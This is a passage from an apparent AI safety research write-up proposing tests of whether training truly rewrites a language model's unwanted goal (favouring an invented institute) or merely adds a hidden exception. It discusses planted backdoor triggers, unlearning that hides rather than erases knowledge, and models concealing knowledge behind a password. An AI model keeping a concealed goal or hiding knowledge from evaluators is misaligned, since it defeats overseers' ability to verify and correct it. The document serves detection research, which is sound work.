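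The researchers would also need to check that the scores act as a goal. Brown and Young offer a suitable test. They put agents in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and fitted one score per object to part of the results. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The designed agent's choices should follow the scores the researchers built in, and should follow the new scores after the researchers change them.

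Such an agent might be too easy to examine, because its goal sits in a separate part. *InterpBench* (2024) describes how to train transformers to implement a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary models. Tracr, the program-to-weights converter in the letter-counting study, instead produces weights that look very different from trained ones. Researchers could use the InterpBench method to embed the goal variable in an ordinary-looking network.

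Success on these maze agents would show that a test can work when the goal is simple and everyone agrees what it is. The test would probably make more errors on a language model, whose goal may be spread over many components or may not exist as one thing. Failure would be more informative, since a test that can't detect a rewritten goal in a maze agent is unlikely to detect one in a language model.

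The other answer is to train language models on data with a known condition built in. If the data reward honest answers in quizzes and the old behaviour in purchases, and the model behaves accordingly on new examples, then its behaviour certainly depends on the kind of task. Researchers could also freeze every layer up to the heads that carry the endorsement, as Kaleem froze the lower layers, to guarantee that the old signal survives. But these steps would not prove that an override suppresses the old goal in quizzes, because the model might have learned a separate goal for quizzes instead.

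Data can't prove that training rewrote a goal, because there may always be a condition that nobody tested. The closest substitute for proof is a comparison with a model that never had the goal. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why matching that model's outputs is not enough. They trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it to imitate a model that had seen only English. Its outputs became almost identical to the English-only model's, but it relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A fresh network trained to imitate the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

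Training a fresh network on an honest model's outputs is therefore the surest way to get a model without the old goal. But a real fix changes a network that used to have the goal, and it may leave the feature v_old in place. If all the "rewritten" examples were fresh networks, a test could score well by checking for any trace of the old goal, then fail on real fixes. So some of the rewritten models should be able to report what the institute recommended, even though they don't follow it.

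The name of a training method doesn't reliably indicate whether the method removed knowledge or hid it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) found that an internal measure of what a model recognises stayed high when the model concealed its knowledge, for instance at 0.93 in a model that needed a password. Representation misdirection, an unlearning method that pushes activations towards a random direction, lowered the measure from 0.85 to 0.39 in Gemma 2 9B, close to the 0.35 for unknown items, and the paper calls this erasure. Kaleem applied the same method to Qwen3 and also found that the facts were no longer readable, but the model relearned them much faster than one that had never seen them. The results don't conflict, since the models differ, but it would have been risky to call the facts in Qwen3 erased.

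### What planted triggers show about measurement

Backdoors are the best available examples of known exceptions. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied the Latin triggers that make Gaperon models switch from English to French or German. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention layers, the neuron layers and the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

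At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, features from all three places could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly, but only features in the residual stream gave strong control over the behaviour. In one case, removing a group of residual-stream features cut French replies to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. Adding an attention feature that identified the trigger perfectly produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected attention features made no difference.

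In the German case, removing a group of residual features cut German replies from 92% to zero, but adding a single feature almost never produced German. Researchers who only tested adding single features could have missed a real exception.

A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so inserting it can break a behaviour before anyone removes a feature. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted the result of removing a feature only if the model still switched language at least half the time with only the autoencoder inserted. In a test of a fix, the fixed model would likewise have to resist the institute's endorsements with only the autoencoder inserted. Otherwise, the old behaviour might return only because the autoencoder had damaged the fix.

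A fix can also cover more than its training examples, as Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted eight triggers in language models, each a set of three unusual words, and then trained copies to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, training a copy to ignore the German trigger also stopped the French one from working. So did training a copy to ignore a trigger that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Training a copy to ignore a trigger that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" barely affected the French trigger, and training on ordinary text without triggers did not stop it either.

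The triggers all had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore strings of unusual words. Researchers could teach the model organism to favour several invented institutes and apply the fix to only one. If it still favours the others, the fix probably applies only under a narrow condition. If it stops favouring all of them, the fix could have rewritten the goal or added an exception for institutes in general.

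To compare two removals, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each component's activations had changed, on average, since before the removal. They then added up the differences:

distance = Σ |change from removal A − change from removal B|

where Σ covers all the attention heads and neuron layers. As training against one trigger continued, another trigger usually kept working until this distance fell below some threshold, then failed quite suddenly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average rank correlation between the distance and the other trigger's success rate was 0.93. The measure compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could score as similar while working differently.

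### The most telling single tests

The most direct test for an exception is to switch off the suspected detector on the inputs used in the fix. Suppose the organism followed the institute 70% of the time, the fixed model does so 6% of the time, and switching off the detector raises the rate to 60%. The intervention has restored (60 − 6)/(70 − 6), or 84%, of the lost behaviour. Switching off random features of similar strength, or the same detector in a twin that got the same fix, should restore almost nothing. If the twin also starts to follow the institute, the intervention is probably creating the behaviour rather than revealing it.

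The detector's effect can't be guessed from what it seems to represent. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a stage in training at which a model does worse than chance because it copies a repeated name. The researchers found a direction that showed whether a name was repeated. Removing the direction made the model less accurate, though it might have been expected to help.

Researchers could test the goal itself by changing the old and new signals and checking whether behaviour follows in every context. One way to do this is to copy a signal's value from one prompt into another. *MIB* (2025) provides a benchmark for finding variables this way, such as the one carried when adding two numbers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) scores how well proposed features behave like the variable when researchers swap in its value from another input. To test for a goal, researchers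 should find the signal in quizzes and then test it in purchases. If the same signal controls behaviour in both, the model is more likely to have a shared goal than two separate habits.

In the three causal models, raising a signal by 1 changes the final score by these amounts:

| | v_old, where the fix was trained | v_old, elsewhere | v_new, where the fix was trained | v_new, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
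| Rewritten | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exception | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reweighted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The "elsewhere" columns assume that the condition fails outside the training context. Researchers can make these measurements without finding the detector, so the measurements can still provide useful evidence if the first test fails. However, researchers need a reliable way to find both signals, which the model may store differently in different tasks.

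Saving checkpoints during the fix would show how the change develops. If training adds an exception, the effect of v_old should fall in quizzes and stay at full strength in purchases throughout. If it reweights the goal, the effect should fall by the same proportion in both. A rewrite might begin in quizzes and spread to purchases later, so an early checkpoint could look like an exception. Researchers should therefore continue training well past the point where the fix seems to work.

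The experiments should also measure the score, not only the answers. In the worked example, k rises steadily, but the answer flips abruptly when k passes two thirds. A threshold like this might explain the sudden failures that Bouger and colleagues saw.

Comparisons between checkpoints need a control for models that have simply learned less. The persona-subspace study used checkpoints to distinguish such models from ones with a blocked mechanism. Blocking a random part of the activations during training left misalignment at 27.5%, compared with 27.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, so blocking a part of that size did not in itself weaken the result. Researchers could test a fix in a similar way by blocking the suspected detector during training. If the model still learns to resist the institute just as quickly, the fix doesn't need that detector, though the model may have learned another.

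Retraining is most informative when the fixed model is compared with a control that never had the goal but got the same fix. Suppose the fixed model needs 1,500 examples to start following the institute, the control needs 3,000, and an untouched model needs 1,000. Compared with the control, the fixed model's savings are 1 − 1,500/3,000 = 50%, so it still had an advantage from its earlier training. The fix made both models that received it resistant to the goal, so a comparison with the untouched model would give savings of −50% and wrongly suggest that nothing useful survived.

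Kaleem guards against simply teaching the answers again by retraining models on half of the removed facts and testing them on the other half, with a control group trained on unrelated facts. Researchers could similarly retrain the organism with endorsements of one kind and test it with another. Even a clear advantage would not distinguish an exception from a rewritten goal that left v_old intact, so researchers should never assign a label based on retraining alone.

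### What a verdict is worth

Suppose a test for exceptions has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, meaning that it detects 80% of exceptions and gives a negative result for 80% of models without one. A positive result is four times as likely for a model with an exception (0.8/0.2), so it moves even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A positive result from a second, independent test with the same accuracy moves them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second result is negative, the odds return to even.

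The meaning of a positive result also depends on how common exceptions are. If one fix in five adds an exception, one positive result raises the probability of an exception from 20% to only 50%. Researchers should also report specificity separately for rewritten and reweighted models, because a test might correctly give negative results for nearly all of one group and few of the other.

With 20 models in each group, these rates would be rough. For a hit rate of 80%, the usual 95% interval is

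0.8 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.8 ± 0.18

or about 62% to 98%. If the true sensitivity and specificity were both 62%, one positive test would move even odds only to 62%, and two independent ones to 73%. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take about 62 models per group.

Even this interval assumes that the 20 models are independent. If they come from five training methods with four models each, and results within a method have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of models is 20/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8, and the interval widens to about ±28 points. Results from Szablewski and colleagues suggest that adding training methods would help more than repeating the same methods with the data in a different order.

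The four measurements are probably not independent. If v_old survives, it can make the feature comparison suggest an exception and also speed up retraining. The circuit test and the tests on unfamiliar inputs may share a guess about when the exception applies, and if that guess is wrong, both can miss a real exception. Narrow training can also leave traces that affect several methods.

Even a small amount of shared error weakens the combined evidence from two tests. Suppose each test has 80% sensitivity and specificity, but half of its errors occur on the same models as the other test's errors, such as rewritten models with an intact v_old. Both tests are then wrong on 10% of the models in each group, and each is independently wrong on one ninth of the rest. Both tests are positive for 0.9 × (8/9)² = 71% of exceptions and 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 11% of other models. Starting from even odds,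 two positive results raise the odds of an exception to 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86%, compared with 94% if all the errors were independent.

Researchers can record all four verdicts for every labelled model and count how often each combination is right, instead of guessing. But four yes-or-no verdicts have 16 possible combinations, so with only 20 models per group, many combinations would not appear at all.

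Error rates from planted models may also not carry over to ordinary fixes. Kaleem's probes and retraining test both worked on the models with known answers, but they disagreed about models that had unlearned the facts in the usual way, across all or several layers. In Qwen3, probes could barely distinguish the model treated with representation misdirection from one that had never learned the facts, scoring 0.50 and 0.54 at two layers, while the retraining test scored 0.82. Kaleem's planted models hid facts in one way, and other methods may leave different traces.

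Besides being blind to the labels, each team should commit to a verdict, or to "cannot tell", before seeing another team's result. The teams should also examine some models with no hint about the condition and others with a short list of possible conditions. Otherwise a failure could mean either that the test doesn't work or that nobody guessed the condition. Szablewski and colleagues had one language model propose each quirk from the tools' output and another, which was given the answer, grade the proposal. A similar arrangement could make hundreds of blind verdicts practical.

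### Results that would count against each explanation

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Rewritten goal | Raising v_old changes the choice in some context more than it does in a twin that never had the goal, or switching off a detector brings the old behaviour back |
| Exception | The effect of v_old is equally small in every context, including contexts where the suspected condition clearly fails, and no intervention on training inputs restores the old behaviour |
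| Reweighting | The effect of v_old falls by very different amounts in contexts where the organism followed the institute equally strongly |

The evidence against an exception is the weakest of these, because researchers may have missed the detector or the context in which it switches off. They can estimate the chance of a miss only if they know how often their search finds planted detectors. For example, if the search finds 80% of them and never reports a detector in a model that has none, a failed search lowers the probability of an exception from 50% to about 17%.

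The distinction may also be one of degree. In the worked example, 1 − ck is the share of the old signal's influence that remains. Researchers could measure this share in many contexts across many ordinary fixes. Values clustered near 0 and near 1 would support a sharp distinction. If the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, any line between a rewritten goal and an exception would be arbitrary. If the values in new contexts fell gradually as the training data became more varied, that would be further evidence of a continuum.

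To check that their tests can detect intermediate cases, researchers could borrow a method from Lee, Foote and colleagues. They took a model with a suppressed ability and partly replaced its weights with noise:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise

The researchers then trained the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. Here α sets how much of the old network is lost, and β sets the strength of the noise. They varied α from 0.1 to 0.8 to get results between simple suppression and starting from a fresh network. A good test's results should change gradually across such a series. If they don't, a clean split into two groups could come from the test rather than the models. Gradual results here would not show that ordinary fixes lie on a continuum.

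If ordinary fixes lie on a continuum between rewriting a goal and adding an exception, researchers should report the original goal's remaining influence in each context rather than a single verdict. A developer could do more with "5% in quizzes and 60% in purchases" than with either label.
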